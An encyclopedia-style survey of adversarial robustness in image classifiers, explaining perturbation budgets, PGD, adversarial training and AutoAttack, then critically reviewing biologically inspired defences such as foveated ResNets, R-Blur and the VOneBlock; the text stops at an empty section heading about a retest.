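# Adversarial robustness from network architecture, including ResNets modelled on the human eye

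## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "lorry". Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from large collections of labelled pictures. Someone who knows how one of these networks works can make it return a wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that people don't notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is the ability to keep returning the right label despite such changes. The usual way to make a network robust is to train it on adversarial examples. A smaller line of research looks for robustness in the network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and the computation each one performs, and some of that work borrows from the human eye and visual cortex. Researchers have often measured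 robustness badly, so the methods need explaining before we can judge whether any of these designs work.

### Definition and budgets

An adversarial example for a classifier f is a picture x′ that is close to a picture x with true label y, but for which f(x′) ≠ y. Researchers define "close" with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make.

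The most common rule is the L∞ norm, which measures the size of a change by the most that any single value moves. Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then rescales to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value by up to 8 steps on the original scale, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change every colour value in the picture this way at the same time.

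The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it restricts their total size but lets the attacker choose how to distribute them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set the limits that most papers now use: 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32×32 colour pictures in ten and a hundred classes, and 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. The L∞ and L2 limits permit quite different attacks. Changing every value in a CIFAR picture by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.7, far over the L2 limit, while an L2 limit of 0.5 would let the attacker change one value by half its range. Neither limit covers rotations or shifts of colour across the whole picture, and *RobustBench* treats robustness to small L∞ and L2 changes as necessary but not sufficient.

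### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the best attack on it when each input can change by at most ε. The attacker raises inputs with positive weights by ε and lowers inputs with negative weights by ε, so every change increases the score. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε·m·n.

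A CIFAR picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. Suppose each has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, although each input contributes only about 0.0003. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by only about 0.017. This is why a network can cope well with random noise and still fail against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With a large budget of 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

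They went on to argue that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason. Designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train, so on this view the architecture is partly at fault, and there is a trade-off between ease of training and robustness. The evidence that deep networks are literally this linear is poor. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version fall in different linear regions of a deep network, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Many small changes can still add up to a large effect, since a deep network also has thousands of inputs that an attacker can change at once.

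### The ResNet

Much of the work on robustness uses a version of the ResNet, or residual network, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced so that very deep networks would train well. A ResNet consists mainly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. Most of these layers are followed by an activation function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

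Adding layers ought never to hurt, because the extra ones could simply pass their input along. He and colleagues found that it did hurt. On ImageNet a plain 34-layer network made more errors than a plain 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), and it did worse on its own training data too. Their remedy was the residual block:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the block's input and F is a stack of two or three convolutional layers. A shortcut carries x around F unchanged, so F only has to learn a correction to x. Where no correction helps, training can shrink F towards zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%.

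A full ResNet for ImageNet begins with one large convolution, followed by four stages of residual blocks. The grid of responses shrinks from 56×56 in the first stage to 7×7 in the last, while the number of filters grows. ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its stages, and ResNet-152 has 3, 8, 36 and 3. The network then averages each filter's responses into one number, and a final linear layer turns those numbers into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The final layer is a linear classifier of the kind just described, except that it works on learned features instead of pixels.

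### PGD and adversarial training

Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the architecture and all the weights. Such an attacker can use the same calculus that trains the network. Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse (most often the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), and on the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, and moves the pixels so that the loss goes up. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in one jump of size ε, the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

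xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

In this formula, θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, ∇ₓL for the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and α for the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction for each value, up or down. Π clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget.

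Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack and also turned it into a defence. Adversarial training, as they formulated it, looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximately solves the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the images PGD has just produced. Because the attack runs against the current weights, the adversarial examples change as the network learns.

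Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack, and also on the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained on single-jump examples with a large budget, the networks learned to classify those examples but showed no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every picture to the same class. A wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps per training picture, classified 45.8% of test pictures correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures it classified correctly, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

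### Why a measured robust accuracy can only fall

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Croce and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays practical as the network grows. Researchers instead estimate it by running an attack and counting a picture as safe if the attack fails on it.

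That count is an upper bound on the number of pictures that are truly safe, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples that exist. When a better attack finds one, the picture no longer counts as safe, and no later experiment can reverse that, because anyone can check the example. The best available figure for a fixed network and budget can therefore only stay the same or fall. Mathematical proofs give lower bounds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to show only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists.

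How far a published robustness figure later falls depends on how hard the researchers tried to break their own network. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This held up fairly well for their own network but not for many others. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced much of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

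Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 reproduces the problem with the loss. The largest logit is still the largest, so every decision stays the same and every adversarial example still works. But the network gives its chosen class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found one published network that already had this problem. PGD became a much better attack on it once they divided the logits by a constant.

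Their answer was AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with every setting fixed in advance:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It begins with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a loss that divides the gap between the correct class and its rival by another gap between logits, so that rescaling the logits changes nothing.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
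- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients.

A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of those 13. The robust accuracy of the network by Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack is still commonly used to measure robustness, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

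Networks that add random noise need a different test, because their gradients change from one run to the next. The code that Croce and Hein (2020) released as *AutoAttack* has a version for them, "rand", which users have to switch on by hand. It keeps only the two Auto-PGD attacks and averages 20 gradients before each step. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *AutoAttackFix*, also criticise AutoAttack for using a single run to determine whether an attack has succeeded, although the same picture might get a different label on the next run.

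RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built, scores every entry with AutoAttack and lists any lower score that another attack achieves. It excludes networks that have zero gradients, contain random components, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture. Croce and colleagues exclude them because these features usually make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and because no standard test handles them reliably. The rule excludes any architecture that adds fresh noise at test time, so robustness figures for such designs come from their own designers or from others who choose to attack them.

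### Gradient masking

The network with the oversized logits is an example of gradient masking. Its gradients do not point towards nearby adversarial examples, so gradient attacks fail even though such examples exist. Athalye and colleagues focus on defences whose construction itself causes gradient masking, and they identify three causes, each with a standard countermeasure.

- **Non-differentiable steps.** A stage that rounds pixel values, for instance, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the network as it is in the forward direction and substitutes a smooth approximation of the stage when computing gradients, a technique known as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
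- **Randomness.** If the network transforms its input at random, one run gives a noisy and possibly useless gradient. The attacker averages the gradients of many runs before each step, which is expectation over transformation (EoT).
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** A defence that feeds its output back through itself many times behaves like an extremely deep network, and its gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of another variable, chosen so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

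Some unexpected attack results are signs of gradient masking. A single-step attack should never beat PGD, and a gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient-based one. An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget should always succeed, since it could replace the whole image. Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not catch every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) later showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five of the usual checks even though its apparent robustness comes from masking.

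The remaining test is the adaptive attack, which someone who understands a particular defence designs to defeat it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they examined, even though most of the defences had already been tested with attacks that their developers considered adaptive. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test. A new defence that scores well on AutoAttack therefore still needs to be tested with attacks designed specifically against it.

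### What counts as an architectural defence

An architectural defence changes the network's own computation to make it robust. It can add a front end (a processing stage that precedes or replaces the first layers), alter the layers and their connections, replace the activation function, or change how the network combines several predictions into one.

A network that is robust by design is attractive mostly because it might avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so taking seven steps per picture multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly eight. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, adds that the true multiple is higher if robustness also requires a larger network, as the results of Mądry and colleagues suggest it does. Their network also lost eight points of clean accuracy. *Adversarial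 Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, still lists training time and the trade-off with clean accuracy among the method's main open problems. Training against L∞ changes also gives only limited robustness under other norms. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the apparent advantages of one network proposed as robust by design, the multi-resolution ResNet of Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan: clean accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10, high claimed robustness, a single pass through the network per picture, and no adversarial training.

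Very few proposals change only the architecture. The multi-resolution ResNet has a new input stage and a new rule for combining predictions, but it also adds random noise to every picture, and its designers fine-tune a network pretrained on ImageNet. Other proposals combine a new layer or activation function with adversarial training. Any of these additions could raise robust accuracy. Noise is the most awkward because it can make a network slightly more robust and also mask its gradients. To attribute a gain to the architecture, an experimenter has to give an ordinary network the same noise and training, and attack both networks equally hard.

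## Networks that imitate the eye's fixations and peripheral blur

The human eye sees only a small part of a scene sharply. Cones, the cells in the retina that respond to colour, are packed most closely in the fovea, the spot that receives the image of whatever a person is looking at. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, report that cones at the centre of the fovea are about 27 seconds of arc (1/133 of a degree) apart, which almost exactly matches the finest detail that the eye's optics let through. The spacing widens quickly further out. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, state that people have sharp vision in less than 1% of their visual field. In the rest, vision depends largely on rods, which respond to brightness but not to colour, so people see the periphery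 blurred and with less colour. They make up for this by moving their eyes from point to point, and each pause is called a fixation. Researchers call the uneven sharpness "foveation" and the distance from the point of gaze "eccentricity".

Foveation is usually explained as a way to save neural resources, which would make any robustness it provides a by-product. Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026) estimate in *FOVI* that the primary visual cortex, or V1, would have to be 1.2 metres long, about 25 times its real length, to process the whole visual field in as much detail as the fovea.

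There are still reasons to expect some robustness from these networks. Blur removes fine patterns that an attacker might otherwise spread across the whole picture. Losing colour leaves the attacker fewer independent values to change. If a network combines its answers from several fixations, a perturbation has to work for most of them at once. But a white-box attacker can compute gradients through the blur, use coarser patterns that survive it, and attack the combined answer directly, so experiments are needed to show how much robustness remains.

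### Cropping as a fixation

*Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) used the simplest version of the idea. Its "foveation" crops one region of the picture, resizes it and gives it to an ordinary network, without adding blur.

Their argument starts from the linear view of adversarial examples. They suppose that the network's score behaves like w·x close to an image x, so a perturbation δ adds w·δ. Cropping and resizing is also a linear operation, T, so the score after it is w·T(x) + w·T(δ). Networks trained on ImageNet have learned to recognise objects at many positions and sizes, so w·T(x) stays close to w·x, but this tolerance doesn't extend to perturbations, so w·T(δ) should be smaller than w·δ.

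Luo and colleagues tested this on three ImageNet networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the five highest scores. One attack used the L-BFGS optimiser to look for the smallest perturbation that caused an error. It cut AlexNet's accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%, and cropping to boxes that human annotators had drawn around the objects brought it back to 78.0%. VGG's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 0.6% and recovered to 82.6% with the same cropping. When a model of visual attention chose three crops instead, AlexNet's accuracy recovered to 70.8%.

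The recovery is less impressive than it looks, because an attack that stops at the smallest successful perturbation leaves the image just across the boundary between two classes, where almost any change may push it back. Luo and colleagues also tested larger perturbations, with an average change of 5.3 per pixel, and AlexNet classified 11.7% of the images correctly without the crop and 54.0% with it.

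More importantly, the attacker in these tests had computed the perturbation for the full picture, not the crop. When Luo and colleagues attacked the cropped picture, accuracy fell to between 1.8% and 3.1%, depending on the network. Shifting the crop slightly restored AlexNet to 76.8%, and they argued that a defender can always switch to a crop the attacker did not use. This defence works only if the attacker prepares for a single crop. An attacker who knows how the defender chooses crops can average gradients over many of them, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT), which Luo and colleagues did not try. Their experiments mainly show that perturbations made for one view often fail on another.

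### Retinal and cortical fixations

Reddy and colleagues built the eye's uneven sampling into the network and let the attacker's gradients pass through all of it. (Later papers often cite this work as Vuyyuru and colleagues, using another form of the first author's name.) They compared four networks, all of them ResNets or built from ResNet parts:

- A standard ResNet, which receives the whole picture.
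- "Coarse fixations", which applies a ResNet to five large crops. It is a control for the effect of averaging several views.
- "Retinal fixations", which resamples the picture so that pixels near the gaze point take up more of it and distant pixels less. The picture keeps its overall size but looks as if a lens had stretched the middle.
- "Cortical fixations", which imitates the range of scales at which V1 cells respond. For ImageNet pictures it takes crops 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide around the gaze point, shrinks each to 40×40, and sends each to its own ResNet branch. A final layer combines the branches. Together they cost about as much computation as one standard ResNet.

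In training, the last three networks used a random gaze point for each picture. In testing, they averaged the logits from five fixed points, one in the centre and four towards the corners. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the retinal network was the most accurate of the four at 62.9%, compared with 59.5% for the standard ResNet and 56.3% for the cortical network.

Most of the attacks were PGD with five steps of size ε/3. Reddy and colleagues ran them on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet, and on subsets of ImageNet with 10 and 100 classes. For L∞ budgets up to 0.02, about 5/255, the two biological designs beat the better of the two baselines by between 0 and about 30 percentage points. The advantage disappeared at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of all four networks was close to 0% at ε = 0.05, where the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 31.3% of the pictures correctly.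 The CIFAR-10 tests included no budget between 0.01 and 0.05, so they did not cover the usual budget of 8/255, about 0.031.

These numbers also depend heavily on what counts as a successful attack. In one test on the ten-class subset, an attack counted only if it pushed the true class out of the top three, and the retinal network scored 84.0% at ε = 0.005, 60.0% at 0.01, 23.6% at 0.02 and 1.4% at 0.05. In another test at ε = 0.005, PGD succeeded only if the network gave a chosen wrong class a probability of at least 80%. The attack failed on only 56% of the pictures that both this network and a standard ResNet normally classified correctly. Every successful attack in this second test is also an ordinary error, so the 84% overstates the network's robustness in the usual sense.

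### R-Blur

Shah and Raj imitated the loss of sharpness and colour more directly with R-Blur, a front end that alters the picture before an ordinary ResNet receives it. R-Blur first adds Gaussian noise to mimic the irregular firing of light-sensitive cells. It then makes a colour copy and a grey copy, blurs each according to distance from the gaze point, and blends the two.

For a pixel at (x, y) and a gaze point at (x_f, y_f), R-Blur defines eccentricity as

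e = max(|x − x_f|, |y − y_f|) / W

where W is the width of the visual field in pixels. This measure gives square zones around the gaze point where a real eye would have round ones, and Shah and Raj chose it because a program can cut out squares quickly. Two curves, fitted by eye to measurements of human vision, turn eccentricity into an estimated acuity D. Colour acuity peaks at the gaze point, while grey acuity is lowest there and rises outwards. The standard deviation of the blur at each pixel is

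σ = βW(1 − D)

with β = 0.05. On a picture 224 pixels wide, σ reaches 0.05 × 224 = 11.2 pixels where acuity is zero, though the largest value in practice was 10.9. Grey acuity never exceeds 0.12, so under this rule the grey copy has a blur of at least 9.9 pixels everywhere. Each pixel of the final picture is an average of the two copies, weighted by their acuities. Near the gaze point the sharp colour copy dominates, and far from it the blurred grey one does.

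Shah and Raj trained the networks with random gaze points. For testing, they adapted DeepGaze III, a network that predicts where people will look, to choose five points per picture, and averaged the logits across those points. They attacked with 25 steps of Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. The datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Ecoset (565 classes of everyday objects), and a ten-class subset of Ecoset. The CIFAR-10 network was a 22-layer wide ResNet, and the others were widened 18-layer ResNets.

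R-Blur was 12 to 25 points more accurate than the plain ResNet on perturbed pictures. On ImageNet and Ecoset, an L∞ budget of 0.002 or an L2 budget of 0.5 reduced the plain ResNet's accuracy to about 10%, while R-Blur's was 35% to 44%. Doubling the budgets reduced the plain ResNet's accuracy to 0% and R-Blur's to between 18% and 22%. These budgets are small, and even the largest L∞ budget in the comparison below, 0.008 (about 2/255), is half the usual ImageNet limit.

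Shah and Raj also trained several rival designs. The table gives their summary figures in per cent. RandAffine averages the network's predictions for five copies of the picture, each slightly rotated, shifted and sheared. R-Warp uses the retinal sampling of Reddy and colleagues, and VOneBlock is a front end modelled on V1, described in the next section.

| Network | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | Ecoset, unaltered | Ecoset, attacked |
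|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 70.3 | 0.1 | 71.2 | 0.8 |
| RandAffine | 68.3 | 2.0 | 67.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Warp | 67.7 | 2.2 | 71.1 | 4.5 |
| VOneBlock | 68.7 | 11.9 | 72.0 | 16.1 |
| R-Blur | 60.5 | 17.2 | 63.3 | 23.8 |
| Adversarial training | 61.3 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 47.5 |

R-Blur was the most robust of the biological designs, but it lost about ten points of accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Adversarial training gave both higher clean accuracy and greater robustness on ImageNet. R-Blur did better on ImageNet images with ordinary damage such as fog, noise and compression, scoring 39.0% against 34.2% for adversarial training and 33.6% for the plain ResNet.

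The table's results are most damaging for R-Warp, which gained two to four points over a plain ResNet, compared with up to 30 in its creators' tests. Some of the difference may come from the data, because ten visually distinct classes are much easier to tell apart than a thousand. The rest probably comes from the attack.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

Five steps of PGD are too few. With steps of ε/3, a pixel value that moves in the wrong direction reaches the edge of the budget in three steps, and the remaining two can't take it to the opposite edge. Reddy and colleagues repeated some tests with 20 steps and found that their designs' lead over the baselines stayed about the same. This is stronger evidence for the ranking of the networks than for any particular accuracy.

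They also ran most of the recommended checks for gradient masking. PGD did at least as well as a single-step attack, and perturbations made on a standard ResNet were much less effective than direct attacks. With a budget of 0.5, PGD reduced accuracy on the 100-class subset to 0%. These results are reassuring, but the comparison with a gradient-free attack used only one image, and the test that replaced the sampling step with a smooth approximation used only two.

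One result in Reddy and colleagues' appendix suggests that at least some of their attacks were badly tuned. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that causes an error, for 100 iterations. It left the retinal network with 81.0% accuracy and the standard ResNet with 69.2%. An undefended ResNet should have almost no accuracy left after an attack with no limit on the size of its changes, so the retinal network's 12-point lead is weak evidence of robustness.

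Shah and Raj checked the number of steps more carefully. They ran Auto-PGD for up to 100 steps. Its success levelled off at 50, and 25 steps came within 0.1% of that, so 25 are enough for this attack. They also replaced the gradient of R-Blur with a simple stand-in, and the attack got weaker, which suggests that the true gradient is useful to an attacker.

The R-Blur paper's handling of randomness is harder to interpret. Its evaluation used a single draw of noise for every test picture, which removes one common cause of masking. The paper also reports that averaging ten gradients per step did not help the attack. If the noise was still fixed in that test, all ten gradients were identical and averaging could not have helped.

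The choice of gaze points is a bigger gap. Shah and Raj computed them from the unattacked pictures and kept them fixed during the attack. In use, the network would have to choose them from the attacked picture, and an attacker could try to steer the gaze towards an uninformative corner. Their results suggest this could matter, since clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by ten percentage points when an oracle picked the best of 49 gaze points for each picture. An attacker who steered the gaze to a bad point could plausibly lower accuracy a good deal.

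More steps of the same attack would not close that gap or substitute for a different loss or a gradient-free search. Neither team ran the full AutoAttack suite, which came out too late for the earlier paper to adopt it as a standard. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all networks without adversarial robustness below 10% accuracy, and for that reason it uses a milder mixture of single-step attacks and PGD. R-Blur would probably keep some of its lead over a plain ResNet under stronger attacks, though its accuracies would probably fall.

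### Which part of the design helps?

Unlike an ordinary network, a foveated one usually averages several views and discards detail, and it may also add noise. The ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time, let us separate the effects of some of these changes.

Averaging views does little by itself. RandAffine averages five views and gained only two to three points over the plain ResNet. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, using ten shifted crops instead of one raised AlexNet's accuracy on the larger perturbations from 33.0% to 36.3%. Reddy and colleagues measured their gains against the better of two baselines, one of which averages five crops, so averaging can't explain those gains. R-Blur, however, improved considerably with several gaze points instead of a single central one, perhaps because each brings a different part of the picture into focus.

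Plain blur also adds little robustness. Shah and Raj replaced their graded blur with a uniform blur of 10.5 pixels, close to the original's maximum, and got a very slight gain in robustness and a loss of clean accuracy. Reddy and colleagues found only a small benefit from Gaussian blur. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), networks trained on images that were partly blurred or filtered to a band of spatial frequencies were no more robust than the baseline. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) applies human-like limits on acuity, contrast and colour during training. Limiting contrast gave a stronger defence than limiting acuity or colour alone, but that comparison rests on one training run per condition.

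The unevenness of the sampling seems to help, because Reddy and colleagues found that uneven sampling improved robustness while uniformly shrinking and enlarging pictures made it worse. They suspect that uneven sampling makes the network learn larger features, but they did not test this. In the cortical network, part of the gain came from the branch with the widest crop, and more came from combining scales. Splitting a ResNet into branches that all received the same kind of input did not improve robustness. Applying retinal sampling before cortical sampling was no better than using only one of them, which is odd if the two mechanisms protect against attacks in different ways.

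For R-Blur, though, the noise added during training contributed most, followed by the graded blur, the use of several gaze points, and the loss of colour. Together, the components raised accuracy on the ten-class Ecoset subset from nearly 0% to 45% at an L∞ budget of 0.008. The plain ResNet in the main comparison was trained without noise, so the reported gain of 12 to 25 points reflects both foveation and training with noise, a much older and simpler method. There is some evidence that foveation helps without noise, because R-Blur trained without it kept more than half of its certified accuracy (explained in a later section).

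The biological detail of the blur may not matter much. Increasing β beyond 0.01 had no significant effect on accuracy or robustness, and at 0.01 the strongest blur on a 224-pixel picture is only 2.2 pixels. A fivefold change in blur had little effect on the network, so it is hard to attribute the result to the close match with human acuity. The experiments do not compare R-Blur on ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet tested with the same noise, number of views and attack.

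### Foveated networks since 2025

Researchers continue to build foveated networks, but few test them for robustness. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) does test one, the Foveated Dynamic Transformer. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, represents each as a list of numbers called a token, and passes information between the tokens. The Foveated Dynamic Transformer adds a "foveation" module that gives every token information from three scales, and a "fixation" module that selects the tokens each layer processes. Every location gets the same three scales, so the network has no blurred periphery. Akkaya and colleagues describe it as inspired by human vision, not as a model of it.

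They trained it on 100 ImageNet classes, without adversarial training, and tested it with twelve attacks and Gaussian noise. With a target of half the tokens per layer, its average accuracy was 33.3%, against 26.3% for DeiT-S, the ordinary transformer it builds on. The 27% improvement they advertise is relative, and the absolute gain is seven points. DeiT-S has no defence, so its average of 26.3% suggests that some of the attacks were mild.

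A version that processes every token still scored 32.5%, so nearly all of the seven points come from the multi-scale features. Processing fewer tokens appeared to help much more. With a target of 20%, accuracy under attack rose to 45.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 75.4%. I am suspicious of that rise. The fixation module keeps a token if one score is higher than another, and this yes-or-no step gives an ordinary gradient attack no information about how to change which tokens are kept. The network may be discarding harmful patches, or the attack may just be weaker. Akkaya and colleagues already use a smooth substitute for the comparison in training, and using it in the attack too could help show which explanation is right.

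Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, built a network that learns where to direct its gaze so that they could study how patterns of eye movement arise. Their table compares 24 such networks on six features, which include the type of foveation, the memory that links fixations and the tasks each can perform, but not robustness.

FOVI does not test robustness to adversarial attacks or corrupted images either. Blauch and colleagues measured only accuracy and the computation required. A large transformer with their foveated input classified 84.4% of ImageNet images correctly from only 3,976 sampled pixels in a single fixation, compared with 87.1% for the same kind of network using all 50,176 pixels.

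FOVI would still be a good way to test how the strength of foveation alone affects adversarial robustness, an experiment that earlier work did not do. It spaces its samples according to the function 1/(r + a), where r is the distance from the gaze point. A small a concentrates the samples at the centre, and a very large a spreads them evenly. An experimenter could therefore vary a while keeping the network, its training and the approximate number of pixels constant, and attack every version equally hard. Blauch and colleagues have already varied foveation in this way to measure clean accuracy, which peaked at a moderate degree of foveation.

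## Networks that imitate cells of the retina and visual cortex

While foveated networks imitate how sharply the eye samples a scene, other networks imitate how individual cells process those samples. Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1), where cells respond to edges and stripes. Neuroscientists have recorded from these cells in monkeys for decades, so a designer can copy a cell's behaviour from measurements instead of leaving the network to learn its own filters. A V1 cell also responds differently each time the same picture appears, and the designer can copy this noise too. When judging these designs, it is hard to separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the other biological features.

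### The VOneBlock

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced the VOneBlock, a front end that models V1 in macaque monkeys. They had noticed that networks tend to be harder to fool when their responses resemble those of V1 cells, a correlation that a later section examines. The block has three stages, which follow a standard description of V1 cells.

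**Filters.** Each channel begins with a Gabor filter, a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges:

g(x, y) = exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are coordinates rotated to the filter's orientation, σ₁ and σ₂ set its size and shape, f is the number of stripes per unit of distance (the spatial frequency), and φ shifts the stripes sideways. The filter responds strongly wherever the picture contains an edge or texture of matching orientation and width. An ordinary ResNet learns its first filters during training, whereas the VOneBlock's filters stay fixed. Their orientations, frequencies and sizes are drawn at random from distributions that neuroscientists measured in V1. Each filter reads only one of the three colour channels.

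Half of the block's 512 channels imitate "simple" cells by applying a ReLU to the filter's response. The other half imitate "complex" cells by combining the squared responses of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so the combined output hardly changes when an edge moves slightly.

**Noise.** The block rescales the responses to match the average number of spikes that a monkey's V1 cell fires in 25 milliseconds, which is 0.324 when a picture is present and 0.073 when none is. It then adds Gaussian noise to every unit, with a variance equal to the unit's response. This imitates real spike counts, whose variance is about equal to their mean. At a response of 0.324, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324 ≈ 0.57, which is larger than the response itself. Later layers can recover the picture only by pooling many units. The noise stays on after training, and each run draws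 a fresh sample.

In a ResNet50, the VOneBlock replaces the first convolution and the normalisation, ReLU and pooling that follow it. Its output is a 56×56 grid, the size the next stage expects, but it has far more channels. A learned 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately, reduces them to the original number. The rest of the network then trains on ImageNet as usual, without adversarial examples. Dapello and colleagues named the result VOneResNet50 and called the family VOneNets.

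### The designers' own attacks

Dapello and colleagues attacked the network with PGD, passing gradients through the whole front end. They wrote the noise as a random number multiplied by the square root of the response, so that gradients could still flow through the response. At every step they averaged 10 gradients, each computed with different noise, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT). They used L∞ budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, and two budgets each for the L2 norm and the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

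Averaged over the six attacks, VOneResNet50 classified 51.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 16.4% for an ordinary ResNet50. On clean pictures, VOneResNet50 scored 71.7% and the ordinary ResNet50 75.6%. An adversarially trained ResNet50 was only slightly better than VOneResNet50 under attack, at 52.3%, and its clean accuracy was only 62.4%. AlexNet and CORnet-S also became much more robust with the new front end.

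That near tie depends on the budgets. A budget of 1/1020 is a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit picture file can store, so saving the attacked picture in such a file would erase the perturbation. Dapello and colleagues chose weak attacks because stronger ones would have pushed the accuracy of all the undefended networks towards zero and hidden the differences between them. This suited their correlation study, but it puts adversarial training at a disadvantage. The adversarially trained network was trained on changes of up to 4/255, four times the larger L∞ budget in the test, and lost clean accuracy as a result.

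The attacks passed some reasonable checks. More PGD steps made them stronger, and larger perturbation budgets eventually reduced accuracy to 0%. It was unclear how quickly the advantage would disappear as the budget grew.

### A retest at the usual budget

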